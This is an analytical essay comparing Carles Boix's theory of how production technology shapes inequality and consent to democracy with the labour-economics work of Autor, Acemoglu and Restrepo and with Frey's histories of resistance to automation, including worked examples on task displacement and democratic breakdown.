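# Carles Boix on automation and democracy, compared with Acemoglu, Autor and Frey

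## Boix's argument: from production technology to consent to democracy

Researchers who study automation and democracy ask whether the machines and software that employers adopt can change the distribution of income so much that people stop accepting election results. Carles Boix, a political scientist at Princeton University, answered this question in *Democratic Capitalism at the Crossroads* (2019) by tracing the history of industrial economies from the factories of Manchester to Silicon Valley. He blames new technology for much of the discontent in today's rich democracies, but thinks they will probably survive it.

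Economists have studied parts of the same subject. David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is known for his work on job polarization, the growth of high-paid and low-paid jobs while middle-paid jobs decline. Daron Acemoglu, also at MIT, shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics for research on how political institutions affect prosperity. He and Pascual Restrepo have written a series of papers that treat automation as machines taking over particular tasks. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian at Oxford, wrote *The Technology Trap* (2019), on why people resisted labour-saving machines in some periods and welcomed them in others.

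Boix starts from a shift, over about a century, in views on whether democracy and capitalism could coexist. In 1842 the historian and politician Thomas Macaulay told the House of Commons that universal suffrage was incompatible with property and civilization. In 1850 Karl Marx also expected votes for workers to endanger bourgeois society. By the 1950s the sociologist Daniel Bell saw a rough consensus in the West on the welfare state, a mixed economy and political pluralism. In *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism* (2023), Boix reconciles the two views by treating them as descriptions of two different economies.

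Employers in each period needed a different kind of worker. Any production technology makes some people more useful to a firm than others. These people are the complementary labour of their period, meaning that when a firm buys more machines, it also wants more of these workers. Their number and the scarcity of their skills affect wages. Wages and profits together make up the distribution of income, which affects how much each group can lose when its opponents win an election. A group will accept defeat if it stands to lose little, but may prefer to have no elections if it stands to lose a great deal.

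### Manchester, Detroit and Silicon Valley

In the first industrial revolution, British manufacturers broke up the work of skilled artisans into short, repeated tasks and then gradually built machines to do them. Factories relied on unskilled workers. In American manufacturing, the skilled share of the workforce fell from 39% in 1850 to 23% in 1910. Pay stayed low while profits grew. Boix reports that in Britain the labour share (the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital) fell from about 60% in 1800 to 45% by 1845, and that men were shorter on average in 1850 than in 1760.

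The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. In the late nineteenth century it was about 0.5 or higher. The old elites and the new factory owners both opposed giving the poor the vote, and by 1914 only about a fifth of independent states combined competitive elections with universal male suffrage.

The assembly line and the electric motor created a need for factory workers who could read a machine's operating instructions, install it and repair it. In iron and steel, the proportion of common labourers fell by half between 1910 and 1931. The large corporations that grew around mass production also needed office staff, and white-collar employees rose from 14.8% of American manufacturing workers in 1920 to 30.5% in 1970.

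Because the complementary workers were now semi-skilled and numerous, pay rose in the middle of the scale. The average annual wage in the American car industry climbed from $594 in 1904 to more than $1,600 in 1924, and earnings in commerce and industry kept pace with productivity until 1975. The Gini coefficient in the North Atlantic economies fell to about 0.3 over the middle decades of the century. Conservative and socialist parties came to accept the same package of free elections, competitive markets and a welfare state. Business also had reason to accept this package, since public spending on schools and health supplied it with trained, healthy workers.

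Computers then reversed part of the levelling. From the 1970s software and microprocessors took over routine work, first in factories and later in offices, and complemented the work of the highly educated. Between 1975 and 2016 American labour productivity doubled, as did the earnings of people with postgraduate degrees, while median earnings stayed flat. Inequality has risen since about 1980, most of all in countries with flexible labour markets such as the United States. Much of continental Europe kept earnings inequality steady, but private employment there barely grew. Boix also cites estimates that trade and the relocation of production abroad caused about a third of the job losses of recent decades.

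The middle period is the most disputable part of this history. Boix attributes the levelling of incomes to demand for semi-skilled workers, rejecting the view of many scholars, including Thomas Piketty, that the world wars or the trade unions caused it. The dates fit his explanation only loosely. Just after the First World War, before most of the levelling had happened, 28 countries had competitive elections and universal male suffrage. Breakdowns and war cut that number to 13 by 1940. Boix also concedes that most European countries had much the same industrial structure in the late 1940s as in the 1920s. He argues that the difference was a pact in which capital and labour each restrained their demands. Democracies with similar technology therefore collapsed in one generation and were stable in the next, so politics has to explain a good deal of the outcome. Boix accepts this, and warns against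 reading his argument as deterministic.

### The condition for consent

Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, turns the last link of the chain into a condition. Democracy lets a majority set policy for everybody, and nobody can be sure beforehand who will win. A group therefore weighs what it expects to gain from living under elections, including the ones it loses, against what it would gain from a dictatorship on its side. From the second figure it has to subtract the cost of imposing that dictatorship, whether by fraud or by taking the vote away from its opponents. Write E for the expected gain from elections, D for the gain from dictatorship and K for the cost of imposing it. The group accepts democracy when

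E > D − K.

Boix had been working on such models for two decades. His *Democracy and Inequality* (2001) already listed some economic equality among the conditions for a stable democracy.

Inequality lowers E for the rich. Suppose the average income is 10, and a majority votes for a 20% tax on all incomes and shares out the proceeds equally. Someone who earns 20 pays 4 and gets 2 back, losing 10% of their income. In a more unequal country with the same average, someone who earns 50 pays 10 and gets 2 back, losing 16%. The majority in the more unequal country also has more reason to raise the tax. Both effects make a friendly dictatorship more attractive to the rich.

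The mobility of assets matters because a government can tax or regulate only what it can reach. A mine owner has to live with whatever the voters decide, while a software owner can move the asset to another country and so has less to fear from an election. Boix expects AI to shift wealth towards assets that owners can use anywhere, which on his reasoning should make the wealthy less worried about democracy. But if the winners from automation can move their wealth out of reach, governments will find it harder to compensate the losers, and Boix's optimism depends partly on that compensation.

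K, the cost of suppression, also depends on technology, both weapons and the tools a government uses to find out about its opponents. Boix cites China, whose surveillance network had 176 million cameras by 2017, and expects AI mostly to help whoever already holds power. He thinks countries with a working constitution and a strong civil society should legislate against the abuse of such tools, which would keep K high.

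### Why Boix expects rich democracies to survive

Boix bases his forecast mainly on the level of income. He counts 69 democratic breakdowns between 1800 and 2007, in which a dictatorship replaced a democracy, as in Germany in 1933 or Chile in 1973. Half happened in countries with an income per head below $2,500, and another third between $2,500 and $5,000. None happened above $10,000. (The only price base given in the chapter is 1996 dollars.) GovAI's *Carles Boix and Sir Tim Besley on Democratic Capitalism at the Crossroads*, the transcript of a talk Boix gave a year after the book came out, puts the yearly chance of a breakdown at about 6% for a poor democracy and roughly zero for a very rich one.

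Boix explains the pattern by the incentives of both poorer and richer people. Poorer voters who see markets raising everyone's living standards demand less redistribution in exchange for growth, and owners who believe in that restraint have less reason to resist elections. Richer people benefit less from each additional dollar, so as a country grows, the taxes a majority might impose hurt them less. Eventually they would lose more by blocking democracy than by paying those taxes.

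That second argument requires more than diminishing marginal utility. With logarithmic utility, each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, but a 20% tax still reduces utility by the same amount at every income. Cutting an income from 10 to 8 reduces utility by ln(10/8), and cutting one from 100 to 80 reduces it by ln(100/80), both about 0.22.

Suppose instead that the utility of consuming an amount c is −1/c, which flattens faster than a logarithm. The same tax then lowers utility by 1/8 − 1/10 = 0.025 at an income of 10, and by 1/80 − 1/100 = 0.0025 at an income of 100. If suppressing democracy lowers utility by 0.01, and a dictatorship would abolish the tax, this person prefers dictatorship at an income of 10 and democracy at 100. For a proportional tax and a fixed utility loss from suppression, the argument holds only if utility flattens faster than a logarithm. It could also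 hold with a logarithm if the loss from suppression increased as countries grew richer. The 2021 chapter specifies no utility function, so how much income protects democracy remains an empirical question.

Boix raises the possibility that equality, rather than income, explains why rich democracies last, since the rich countries of the twentieth century were also unusually equal. If so, a rich country that automation makes very unequal can't count on its wealth to keep it democratic. In the GovAI talk, Boix favoured a more equal economic structure as the explanation, without excluding the others.

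The 2021 chapter gives two replies. The first is that mass poverty has disappeared from the advanced economies. Around 1850, about half of western Europeans had incomes like those of today's poorest African countries. Now more than 90% of people in Europe and North America have incomes at least as high as the 95th percentile there in the first half of the nineteenth century. The end of mass poverty removes an old source of riots, coups and civil wars, however the rest of the income is divided. The second reply is that high levels of development cancel the negative effect of inequality on democratic stability, as Pablo Beramendi, Boix and Daniel Stegmueller found in a study of all sovereign countries since 1900.

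The second reply is hard to test because the data include almost no rich and extremely unequal democracies, the case of most interest. On a scale of 0 to 100, the Gini coefficients that Boix plots for 1900 to 2017 run from 25 to above 80 among poor countries, but only from 20 to 45 among rich ones. Some of the older figures are extrapolated from a statistical model. By 2023 Boix was writing, more cautiously, that development "attenuates" the effect of inequality. The question is also unsettled in theory. Jung and Sunde, in *Inequality, Development and the Stability of Democracy*, built a model in which some distributions of resources rule out democracy at any level of development.

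Other political scientists doubt that fights over redistribution bring down many democracies. Kaufman (2025), in *Democratic Resilience in the United States*, calls the evidence for a link between high inequality and breakdown "mixed, at best", and criticizes Acemoglu and his co-author James Robinson as well as Boix on this point. Kaufman's research with Stephan Haggard found that conflicts between elites and masses over redistribution accounted for only a limited number of breakdowns among the democracies founded since the 1970s. This finding makes inequality look less dangerous, but it also suggests that rich democracies survive for reasons other than Boix's explanation that their wealthy citizens are indifferent to taxes. Kaufman lists literacy, larger middle classes and more diverse private sectors among the possible reasons.

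There is more agreement on the forecast itself. Treisman (2023), in *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy*, also uses historical data and estimates that the probability of a breakdown in the United States is extremely low. Kaufman describes Hungary, with an income per head of $25,703 in 2024, as the wealthiest backsliding country to succumb to authoritarianism. That figure is in recent dollars, so it is of little use for testing Boix's $10,000 line, but the failures since 2007 do include fairly prosperous countries.

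All these counts concern breakdown. In democratic erosion, an elected government gradually weakens fair elections, civil liberties or the checks on its own power, and the country may remain a democracy throughout. Income seems to protect much less against erosion than against breakdown. Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, studied 23 spells of erosion in 22 countries between 1995 and 2020. Once they controlled for inequality, income per head had no detectable effect unless they also controlled for the year, and then it was only borderline significant. Inequality did predict erosion. In their simplest model, a country as equal as Sweden has a 4% risk of being in a spell of erosion in a given year, and a country as unequal as the United States has an 8.4% risk. These are correlations, though they held across more than a hundred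 versions of the model.

The United States is now the clearest example of a democracy eroding badly without breaking down. According to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), it lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years, after its index of legislative constraints on the president fell by a third in a year. Its scores for elections stayed stable. The country's income is far above $10,000 per head, but Boix's record covers only breakdowns and doesn't show how far a rich democracy can erode. He did allow for such erosion in 2021, when he thought a full democratic crisis in the rich world unlikely but worried about what AI would do to the quality of democracy.

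### What re-equilibration depends on

Besides income, Boix has another reason for confidence, which he calls re-equilibration. When a shock hurts enough voters, politicians who want to keep their seats have to respond. They might pay for retraining and education, or even pass regulations that block the new technology, which is one of the few points in Boix's account where politics affects technology rather than the reverse. If the policies work, the strain eases and people continue to accept elections. This works only if the shock is neither too sudden nor too large. Politicians also respond above all to the decisive voter, so they may not address harm to people who are outside the winning coalition or have stopped voting.

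Compensation worked under favourable conditions in the twentieth century, because employers in the age of the assembly line needed most of the workforce and so had an interest in schools and public health. Boix considers two futures for AI: quasi-automation, in which it replaces all but very high-skilled workers, and full automation, in which it replaces everyone. In either case, AI firms would need few employees and might resist paying for broad public programmes. Voters without access to the good jobs might demand direct redistribution instead of training. Workers would then need more compensation while business had less reason to support it, and the argument over who pays would be harsher than in the postwar decades.

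Re-equilibration also fails if the beneficiaries of automation can buy enough influence to ignore the majority, and the American figures that Boix collects are not encouraging. Until the early 1990s, the richest 0.01% of households gave 10% to 15% of all contributions to federal election campaigns. In 2012 they gave 40%. Their donations roughly matched those of trade unions in the 1980s and were four times as large by 2012. Union membership has fallen from about a third of American workers just after the Second World War to around 10% now. The donation figures cover only the United States, where elections are unusually expensive, and Boix doesn't show a comparable trend in Europe, though unions have shrunk there too. He proposes limits on corporate donations, public campaign money that each citizen assigns to a candidate, and an active antitrust policy.

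Poorer countries have less of what the optimistic case relies on. Many of them industrialized by offering cheap labour to foreign firms, but a fully robotized plant doesn't need cheap labour, so companies may move production back to the rich countries where their customers live. Boix thinks that some industrializing economies could stop growing or shrink, just as automation widens the gap between their skilled and unskilled workers. Their governments have less money and weaker administrations to limit the harm, and he expects the existing democracies among them to become more fragile. In the dictatorships, rulers whom AI doesn't harm face no elections that could force them to respond.

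## Which workers technology replaces: Autor's routine jobs and Acemoglu and Restrepo's tasks

In his account of complementary labour in the computer age, Boix draws on labour economists, including David Autor, who start from the tasks people do at work rather than their qualifications.

### Routine tasks and the shrinking middle

By the late 1990s economists knew that firms with more computers also employed more graduates, but not why computers made graduates worth hiring. Autor, Levy and Murnane looked for the reason in what computers can do in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). Computers follow instructions written in advance, so they can take over routine tasks, which are tasks a machine can perform by following explicit rules. Moving windscreens into place on an assembly line is routine in this sense, and so is much of the work of bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone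 operators. Driving through city traffic is easy for most adults, but in 2003 nobody could write down the rules that drivers follow, so it counted as non-routine, as did managing people and solving new problems.

Their model divides production into the two kinds of work. Write R for routine labour, C for computing and H for non-routine labour. Output is

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × H^β,

where β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of non-routine work. Routine workers and computers appear as a simple sum because the model treats them as interchangeable. No firm will pay more for a unit of routine work than for the computing that does the same job, so routine pay falls along with the price of computing. Firms also buy more computing, which makes non-routine workers more productive, as when a lawyer can search a full database of cases. If β is one half, halving the price of computing halves the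 pay for a unit of routine work and doubles the pay for a unit of non-routine work.

To test the model, Autor and colleagues matched official descriptions of American occupations with census and survey data for 1960 to 1998. Routine work began to decline in the 1970s, mostly in the industries that were computerizing fastest. The shift away from routine work was too small to detect reliably in the 1960s, before most offices had computers. It later appeared among workers at every level of education, so rising school attendance can't be the main cause. The model could explain about 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations that kept the same name.

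Many routine jobs paid middling wages. Cleaners, waiters and carers earn less, but much of their work is manual and non-routine, and computers neither replaced it nor helped with it much. Autor and Dorn (2009), in *The Growth of Low Skill Service Jobs*, argue that automation even raised demand for such services, because consumers like variety and don't spend all the savings from cheaper goods on more goods. Comparing local labour markets across the United States, they found that areas that had specialized in routine work adopted more information technology, moved more low-skilled workers into service jobs and attracted more skilled workers. Earnings there grew at the top and the bottom of the pay scale. The loss of routine jobs and the growth of service and skilled ones produce job polarization.

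Boix uses this research to describe the Silicon Valley period. He cites an estimate that almost 45% of working-age Americans had routine jobs in the mid-1980s, compared with 31% in 2014. Managers and professionals grew from almost 28% of civilian employment in 1980 to 39% in 2010. Routine work declined in different workplaces for men and women. Restrepo (2025) shows in *How Computer Automation Transformed the Work Landscape* that routine manual jobs fell from 25% of employment among men without a college degree in the early 1960s to 12% in 2022. Among women without a degree, routine office jobs fell from 55% to 35%.

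In his 2021 chapter, Boix writes much more about the growth of high-paid jobs than about the growth of low-paid ones. He also reports that real wages fell for the lowest-paid fifth of American workers. This need not contradict Autor and Dorn, because they compared areas with one another, and low-paid workers can do better in one area than in another even while their wages fall nationally. The loss of middle-paid work matters most for Boix's argument, since he credits the rising pay of middle-paid workers with making democracy acceptable to both rich and poor.

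### Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model

The distinction between routine and non-routine work explains which workers lose from computers, but not whether workers as a whole lose. To address that question, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a range of tasks that firms assign to people or machines. When machines take over a task, firms no longer need labour for it. This displacement effect always lowers the labour share in that industry. But automation also cuts costs, and cheaper production raises output, which increases demand for labour in the tasks that people still do. This is the productivity effect. Total wages rise after automation only if the productivity effect is larger than the displacement effect.

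Technology also creates work. Computers replaced many clerks but created jobs in database design and computer security. The reinstatement effect is the increase in demand for labour from new tasks that people do better than machines.

Suppose production consists of 100 tasks of equal value, and people do 60 of them. If output is worth 100, workers earn 60. Machines then take over ten of these tasks, so the labour share falls to 50%. Total wages stay at 60 only if output rises by 20%, to 120. If the machines raise output by only 5%, total wages fall to 52.5. Now suppose ten new tasks for people replace ten that machines were doing. People again do 60 of the 100 tasks, and the labour share returns to 60%.

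The paper expresses the same idea with two numbers, N and I. Tasks run from N − 1 to N, and machines do those up to a point I. In the simplest case, where each task takes a fixed share of spending, the labour share equals N − I. Automation raises I and new tasks raise N.

A highly productive machine can therefore be better for workers than a mediocre one. Acemoglu and Restrepo worry most about "so-so technologies", which are just good enough to replace people but save little money. Their example is automated customer service, which displaced staff without much improving the service. Automation also saves more when it replaces scarce, expensive labour than when it replaces cheap labour. This may be why it seems to have done less harm in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where middle-aged production workers are scarce, than in the United States.

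### What the American data show

No statistical office counts tasks, so Acemoglu and Restrepo had to infer changes in them from the accounts of 43 private industries for 1947 to 1987 and 61 for 1987 to 2017. They subtracted what changes in wages and the cost of capital would explain from the change in each industry's labour share, and attributed the remainder to changes in tasks. They counted a negative remainder over a five-year window as displacement and a positive one as reinstatement.

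| Effect on total US wages per head, % a year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Productivity | +2.4 | +1.54 |
| Displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Actual growth of total wages per head | +2.5 | +1.33 |

(Shifts between industries and changes in relative prices make up the small differences.)

Automation was already displacing workers in the postwar decades, but new tasks made up for almost all of the displacement. After 1987 displacement sped up and reinstatement slowed down, and the gap between them reduced labour demand by about 10% over thirty years. Slower productivity growth took 0.86 percentage points off the yearly growth of wages, compared with 0.34 for the change in tasks. The slower productivity growth and the change in tasks may have a common cause, since so-so technologies displace workers without raising productivity much.

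Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate displacement as a remainder, so they acknowledge that their method could also count the effects of employers gaining more power to hold down wages, or sellers to raise prices. They checked their figures against more direct evidence and found that industries with more robots or more routine jobs had larger shifts against labour, while industries with many new job titles had shifts in its favour. The fall in the labour share itself is well documented. Boix cites figures showing that labour's share of American national income fell from about 64% in the postwar decades to 58% after the mid-1980s, and that the labour share fell by five percentage points across 59 countries between 1975 and 2013.

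Industrial robots allow a sharper test, because some places adopted many more of them than others. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) measured the robot exposure of each local labour market in the United States. For each industry, they multiplied its share of local employment before robots spread by the number of robots it later added per thousand workers, then summed the results. If carmakers added 20 robots per thousand workers and no other industry added any, a town where car factories had employed 10% of workers would have an exposure of 2 robots per thousand workers, and a town where they had employed 1% would have an exposure of 0.2.

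American firms might buy robots for reasons that also affect jobs directly, such as a labour dispute. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used only the part of American adoption that tracked adoption in the same industries in European countries that were ahead in robotics. Between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the local population in work by 0.39 percentage points and local wages by 0.77%, relative to an area with no exposure. That is about six jobs lost per robot, including jobs in shops and other local services that lost customers. On these figures, the share of people in work would fall by 0.7 percentage points more in the more exposed of the two towns than in the other.

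The places most affected by robots had followed similar trends to other places between 1970 and 1990, and the result doesn't depend on the car industry. Other investment in information technology had no similar effect on jobs, so the finding applies to machines that replace workers, not to new technology in general.

The national effect is smaller, because people elsewhere benefit from cheaper goods and higher profits. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that each additional robot per thousand workers lowers national employment by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%, though this estimate relies on their model of trade between areas. American industry added only about one robot per thousand workers over the whole period, so robots did little harm nationally, though they seriously hurt some manufacturing districts.

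Software automation affected many more people than robots did. In a 2022 study that Restrepo summarizes, he and Acemoglu estimated the share of tasks that each group of American workers lost to all forms of automation between 1980 and 2016. They based these estimates on the industries where each group worked in 1980, its concentration in routine jobs, and the decline in each industry's labour share that automation could explain. The average worker lost 15% of their initial tasks. Workers without any college education lost 25%, while graduates lost few. If a group lost ten percentage points more of its tasks than another, its wages fell by 17% relative to the other group's, a relationship that did not exist before the computer era.

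Differences in task loss statistically account for 70% of the differences in wage trends between groups, but this is a correlation. When the model also includes productivity gains and displaced workers competing for other people's jobs, automation explains 48% of the wage changes and 80% of the rise in the pay advantage of college graduates. It doesn't explain the rapid growth of pay at the very top. In the model, automation raised output by 20% but the average wage by only 6%, and some groups ended up poorer.

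### Was Detroit different?

These estimates support Boix's view of the computer age, but the task model explains what happened differently. Boix ranks workers by skill and argues that each era favours one level: unskilled workers in Manchester, semi-skilled workers in Detroit, and highly educated workers in Silicon Valley. In the task model, a wave of machines can help or hurt workers in any era, depending on how much new work appears alongside it.

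For example, horse-drawn reapers and harvesters cut the labour share in American agriculture from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870. In industry the labour share rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% in 1890, as factories and offices created new jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo read these figures as displacement in agriculture and reinstatement in industry. Boix's account of the same decades stresses the fall in the skilled share of manufacturing workers. Both accounts can be right, because Acemoglu and Restrepo describe how much of the income went to labour, while Boix describes which workers received it.

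The difference is harder to reconcile for the middle of the twentieth century. In *Technology and Labor Markets*, Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) tested how inventions affected American occupations over a much longer period than earlier studies covered. They used a language model to describe the tasks of each census occupation in every decade from 1850 to 2010, then measured how closely the text of new patents resembled those descriptions. They counted an occupation as highly exposed to technology if its tasks resembled many new patents. Their main results begin after 1900 because the early census categories are unreliable.

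Throughout the twentieth century, technology shifted employment towards occupations with more education and higher pay. Liu and colleagues also found that it was squeezing middle-paid occupations well before 1980, with some evidence of this between 1910 and 1960. The squeeze became stronger after 1980.

Some of this fits Boix's account well. Machines replaced manual work in every period, but inventions related to cognitive work were associated with rising employment in the occupations concerned until the 1960s, when the relationship turned negative. Detroit's technology complemented people who could read and calculate, and Boix emphasizes the need for workers who could follow a machine's operating instructions. Such workers were well educated compared with common labourers, even if they were only semi-skilled compared with engineers.

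Technology favoured the better educated both when incomes were levelling and when they were moving apart, so its direction alone can't explain the difference between the two periods. The supply of schooling might. If schools turn out educated workers faster than employers' demand for them grows, their pay advantage shrinks even though technology favours them. New tasks could also explain part of the difference, since reinstatement closely matched displacement before 1987. Liu and colleagues measured employment, not the income distribution, so they haven't refuted Boix's explanation of the levelling. But their findings make it hard to believe that demand for semi-skilled labour alone produced it, and more plausible that unions, schools and wars, which he plays down, also contributed.

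### Quasi-automation, full automation and the AI of today

Boix's two 2021 scenarios for AI differ in who gains. Under quasi-automation, owners of capital and the highly educated workers whom firms still need gain, and everyone else loses. Conflict could stay mild if enough people acquired the necessary skills and there were enough skilled jobs for them. Under full automation, even the best-educated workers lose, retraining is useless, and all income from production goes to the owners of capital. In the example with 100 tasks, people would do none, and machines would take over any new tasks as soon as they appeared. Boix allows that some industries could resemble one scenario and some the other.

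He thought quasi-automation was the more likely outcome but didn't say when it might come. His main evidence was *The Future of Employment* (2017), in which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, estimated how easily computers could take over each of several hundred occupations. They put 47% of American employment in the high-risk group, including most office, transport and production work. Low-skilled, low-paid jobs were the most vulnerable.

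Other forecasts from those years differ widely. In a note, Boix mentions a World Bank estimate that machines could take over between 50% and 60% of jobs in Europe and the United States, and an estimate by Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn that only 9% of jobs in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, are highly automatable. Much of the gap arises because Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations, while Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn looked at what individual workers said they did. Two bookkeepers may do quite different work, and one who often deals with clients is harder to replace.

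Neither figure is a forecast of unemployment. Acemoglu and Restrepo object that such studies leave out how other industries and occupations respond to automation. Even if we know that machines could take over ten tasks out of 100, we can't infer from that how much output will grow or how many new tasks will appear.

Boix's scenario depends more on the ranking of jobs by their risk of automation than on the total number at risk, and that ranking now looks doubtful. In 2003 Autor and colleagues wrote that very few computer technologies could draw inferences from models, solve novel problems or form persuasive arguments. Current AI systems do all of these, along with much of the work that Boix expected to remain with the highly educated. Restrepo's explanation is that earlier software needed explicit rules, whereas AI can learn skills that people have but cannot put into words. He cites a 2024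 estimate that 16% of employment is in occupations where AI could do more than half of the core tasks.

Liu and colleagues go further and predict that AI will partly reverse the twentieth-century trend. In their model, AI mainly replaces cognitive work, so demand shifts towards occupations with less education, lower pay and more men. This would be nearly the opposite of quasi-automation. For example, an electrician might keep most of their tasks while an accountant lost most of theirs. The prediction assumes that AI takes over cognitive tasks that require little previous experience, so senior professionals could still do well.

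Their historical results suggest that employment falls when a technology replaces most of an occupation's tasks, as automatic switching did for telephone operators. When it replaces only a few, workers can spend more time on the rest, and employment may even rise. An AI system that drafts documents could therefore make an experienced lawyer more valuable, but one that also researched the law, advised clients and negotiated could make the lawyer redundant. As AI becomes able to do more of each profession's tasks, there is less reason to expect highly educated workers to be safe from replacement.

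Employment and pay by level of education are a better guide to which of these futures is arriving than the labour share, which would fall under both of Boix's scenarios and could also fall under a reversal. If graduates begin to fare worse relative to manual workers, income gaps among workers could narrow even as the gap between workers and owners of capital widens. Boix's proposal to move people into more skilled work would then help much less, because it would send them towards the jobs that AI does best. But compensation might attract more political support if the people who needed it included lawyers and accountants.

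## Whether societies choose their technology: Frey, Acemoglu and Boix on power

Besides compensating the people automation harms, governments can ban a machine, protect its owners from rioters, or pay for research into a different one. Frey, Acemoglu and Boix disagree most about how much these choices determine what technology does to workers.

### Frey's technology trap

In *The Technology Trap*, Frey classifies inventions by how they affect the people already doing the work. A replacing technology takes over a worker's job, as the cash machine did for many bank tellers. An enabling technology makes workers more productive in jobs they keep, as the typewriter did for clerks. Frey thinks replacing technology dominated the first industrial revolution and enabling technology the second, according to The National Interest's review of the book. He believes computers have brought back the conditions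 of the first.

For centuries rulers often sided with the workers, because unemployed craftsmen might riot. Frey and Rahbari recount in *Automation and its enemies* that many European cities banned automatic looms for this reason in the seventeenth century. *Automation a boon or bane for workers*, a review from the European think tank FEPS, adds that Francis I of Austria blocked new factories in Vienna as late as the start of the nineteenth century. The practice may be ancient. In *Automation and Repression*, Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026) repeat a story that the Roman emperor Vespasian rewarded an engineer for a cheap way to move heavy columns but refused to use it, saying that he had to feed the poor.

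The British government sided with the manufacturers. Britain's new commercial class profited from machinery and had enough influence in Parliament to protect it. Workers petitioned Parliament unsuccessfully to keep the machines out. When the Luddites rioted against mechanized factories between 1811 and 1816, the government sent 12,000 troops against them, a larger force than Wellington took to the Peninsular War in 1808. Frey suggests that this policy may explain why Britain industrialized first.

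The Luddites understood their own interests. From about 1770 to 1840, output per worker rose while real wages stagnated, and industrialists' rate of profit doubled. Economic historians call these decades Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. Industrialization eventually made almost everyone richer, but a weaver who lost his trade in 1812 was unlikely to share in the gains.

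Few of those workers could vote, whereas people who lose their jobs to machines today can. Frey fears they will use their votes to stop automation and so give up its long-run benefits, which is the trap of his title. Frey and Rahbari cite a 2017 survey in which 85% of Americans favoured policies to limit machines mainly to hazardous work. Boix counts such restrictions, which Frey sees as the danger, among the ways elections can repair the damage from a shock.

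Frey's two categories describe individual workers better than whole periods. A tractor enables the farmer who drives it and replaces the labourers who brought in the harvest. The National Interest points out that the share of Americans working on farms fell from 64% in 1850 to 18.3% in 1929, largely because of machinery, so technology that replaced workers was spreading quickly well into Frey's enabling period. Wages could still rise because new work in factories and offices offset the loss of farm jobs, as Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model allows.

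### From angry workers to entrenched firms

Frey (2025) describes a different obstacle in *How Progress Ends*. He argues that decentralized societies are good at exploring new technologies, while bureaucracies are good at scaling up those that already work. A country that grows rich by copying and scaling up existing technologies may therefore stagnate when it has to invent new ones.

Frey's main example is the Soviet Union, as he explains in The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*. In its years of rapid growth, it could send delegations to Detroit to learn mass production, then compare factories to make sure managers didn't slack. This stopped working in the 1970s, when growth came to depend on computers. A Soviet engineer with a new idea could ask the Red Army for money, and then perhaps two or three other bodies. If they all refused, the idea got no funding. In the United States, one venture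 capital firm turned down Google in 1999, but others invested.

In 2019 Frey thought displaced workers might halt progress, but he now worries more about established companies and officials. He says American tariffs, with their complex exemptions, favour firms with political connections, and large technology companies buy start-ups, sometimes only to close them. He thinks the Chinese government is putting security and national strength ahead of growth. Frey has moved closer to Acemoglu, since both now worry about the power of large firms. However, Frey mainly asks whether innovation will continue, while Acemoglu asks who will benefit from it.

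In a review of *How Progress Ends*, Gardiner (2025) admires the book but doubts that its hypothesis is precise enough to test. Almost any stagnating country has had either too much central control or too little, and it is easy to decide in hindsight which it was.

### Acemoglu on the direction of technology

Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, another MIT economist, argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that workers do not automatically share in the gains from new technology. They share in them only if the technology makes workers more useful to employers, usually by creating new tasks, and workers have enough power to claim part of the profit. On this view, Engels' pause was neither inevitable nor necessary for Britain's later prosperity. Manufacturers chose machines that replaced people, and the state helped them keep workers weak.

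Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, describe three imaginary AI systems for aircraft maintenance, two of which illustrate the choice between replacing workers' expertise and supporting it. One guides an untrained person through each repair, so the airline no longer needs certified mechanics. The other analyses a mechanic's photographs and data, suggests tests and helps with training, but leaves the judgement to the mechanic. An airline could adopt either to make repairs cheaper and more reliable, but only the second keeps the mechanic's expertise valuable.

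The paper gives several reasons why firms may not buy the second kind of tool even if it is very useful, and the most interesting concerns bargaining power. Suppose a firm has revenue of 100 and pays 60 in wages, which include a premium because its staff are hard to replace. A machine that makes them replaceable lowers revenue to 95 and wages to 45. Ignoring the cost of the machine, profit rises from 40 to 50 although the firm produces less. Employers can therefore gain from automation that makes the economy as a whole poorer.

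AI developers also have incentives to pursue automation. Many already sell automation software to large companies, and the field's most prestigious goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson describe as machines that exceed all human capabilities. They admit that nobody has authoritative figures on how much AI investment goes into automation and that their impression is based on anecdotes. Their explanation of why firms might choose badly is more convincing than their evidence of how often firms do so.

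### Does technology lead and politics follow?

Boix and Acemoglu start from similar theories of democracy. Boix's *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003) and Acemoglu and James Robinson's *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) both treat democracy as a conflict over redistribution, in which the rich weigh higher taxes against the cost of repression. Acemoglu and Robinson put more weight on the threat of revolution, arguing that the rich may extend the vote because workers wouldn't believe a promise to share income after the threat had passed.

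The two differ over where inequality comes from. For Boix, new production technology changes which workers firms need, and governments have to deal with the consequences. In his 2023 chapter, he says that the survival of democratic capitalism also depends on the strategies policy-makers develop "in response to the technological transformations". He therefore doesn't think technology determines the outcome, but he still treats technological change as the initial cause.

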